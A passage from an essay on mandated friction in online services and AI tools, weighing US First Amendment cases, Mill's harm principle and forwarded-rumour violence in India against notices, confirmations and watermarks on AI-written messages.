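In *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023), law professor Brett Frischmann and Dangerous Speech Project founder Susan Benesch argue that governments should be able to require friction in online services. They criticise the assumption that these services should always be as quick and effortless as possible. Companies remove obstacles to keep people engaged, and users lose moments in which they might have stopped to think. Governments already slow people down offline, for instance with speed bumps, and Frischmann and Benesch see a case for similar measures online.

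The title refers to a doctrine in American constitutional law. Under the First Amendment, a government may regulate the time, place and manner of speech if the rule doesn't depend on what people say, is narrowly tailored to a significant public interest, and leaves people other good ways to communicate. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court let New York City control the volume of concerts in Central Park. A law requiring every AI agent to ask for confirmation before it emails more than 50 people would have a good chance of passing this test, because it would apply whatever the email said and the user could still send it.

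A law requiring a notice on messages that advise people to stop taking their tablets would be much harder to defend, because American courts usually strike down rules that depend on content. American law therefore favours untargeted friction, which stops the largest number of harmless shares. But in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics in Massachusetts because they burdened far more speech than necessary, and someone could say the same of a rule that stops 297 harmless shares to prevent ten harmful ones. A rule based on the number of recipients or hops could avoid both problems, since it ignores content but still concentrates on messages that travel widely.

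A legal duty to mark text also raises the question of anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets about a school tax, despite an Ohio law against them. Claude's mark takes away less anonymity than the Ohio law did, because it identifies the tool, not the author. A mark that contained a user identifier would be much closer to the rule the Court rejected.

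These limits apply to governments. Anthropic and WhatsApp may add any friction they like to their own products, including friction that depends on content. A user's main protection is the freedom to leave, which protects users more with an assistant than with a messaging app.

### The interests of the people who receive the message

The complaint about paternalism mostly doesn't apply to a notice about blood-pressure tablets, because the notice mainly protects the man's relatives, who didn't ask for the advice and may act on it. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill opposed forcing people to do what is good for them but accepted that society may use force to prevent harm to others. The notice is much milder than force, since the man can dismiss it with one click.

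The people at risk may not be in the chat. In 2017, a WhatsApp rumour about child kidnappers in the Indian state of Jharkhand led to mob violence that killed seven people. By July 2018, How We Get To Next had counted at least 30 deaths that year in violence linked to forwarded messages. Delaying 30 birthday greetings for each harmful message stopped would be a minor harm compared with deaths like these. But most harmful messages do far less damage, and recipients also lose out when a harmless message doesn't arrive, particularly if it is a flood warning.

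Recipients' interests also bear on Gruber's demand that a writing tool serve only its user. Drivers pay for catalytic converters that mostly benefit people outside the car, and few now think this corrupts the car. But a catalytic converter reduces pollution, whereas a watermark does little to protect the man's relatives if they can't check it.
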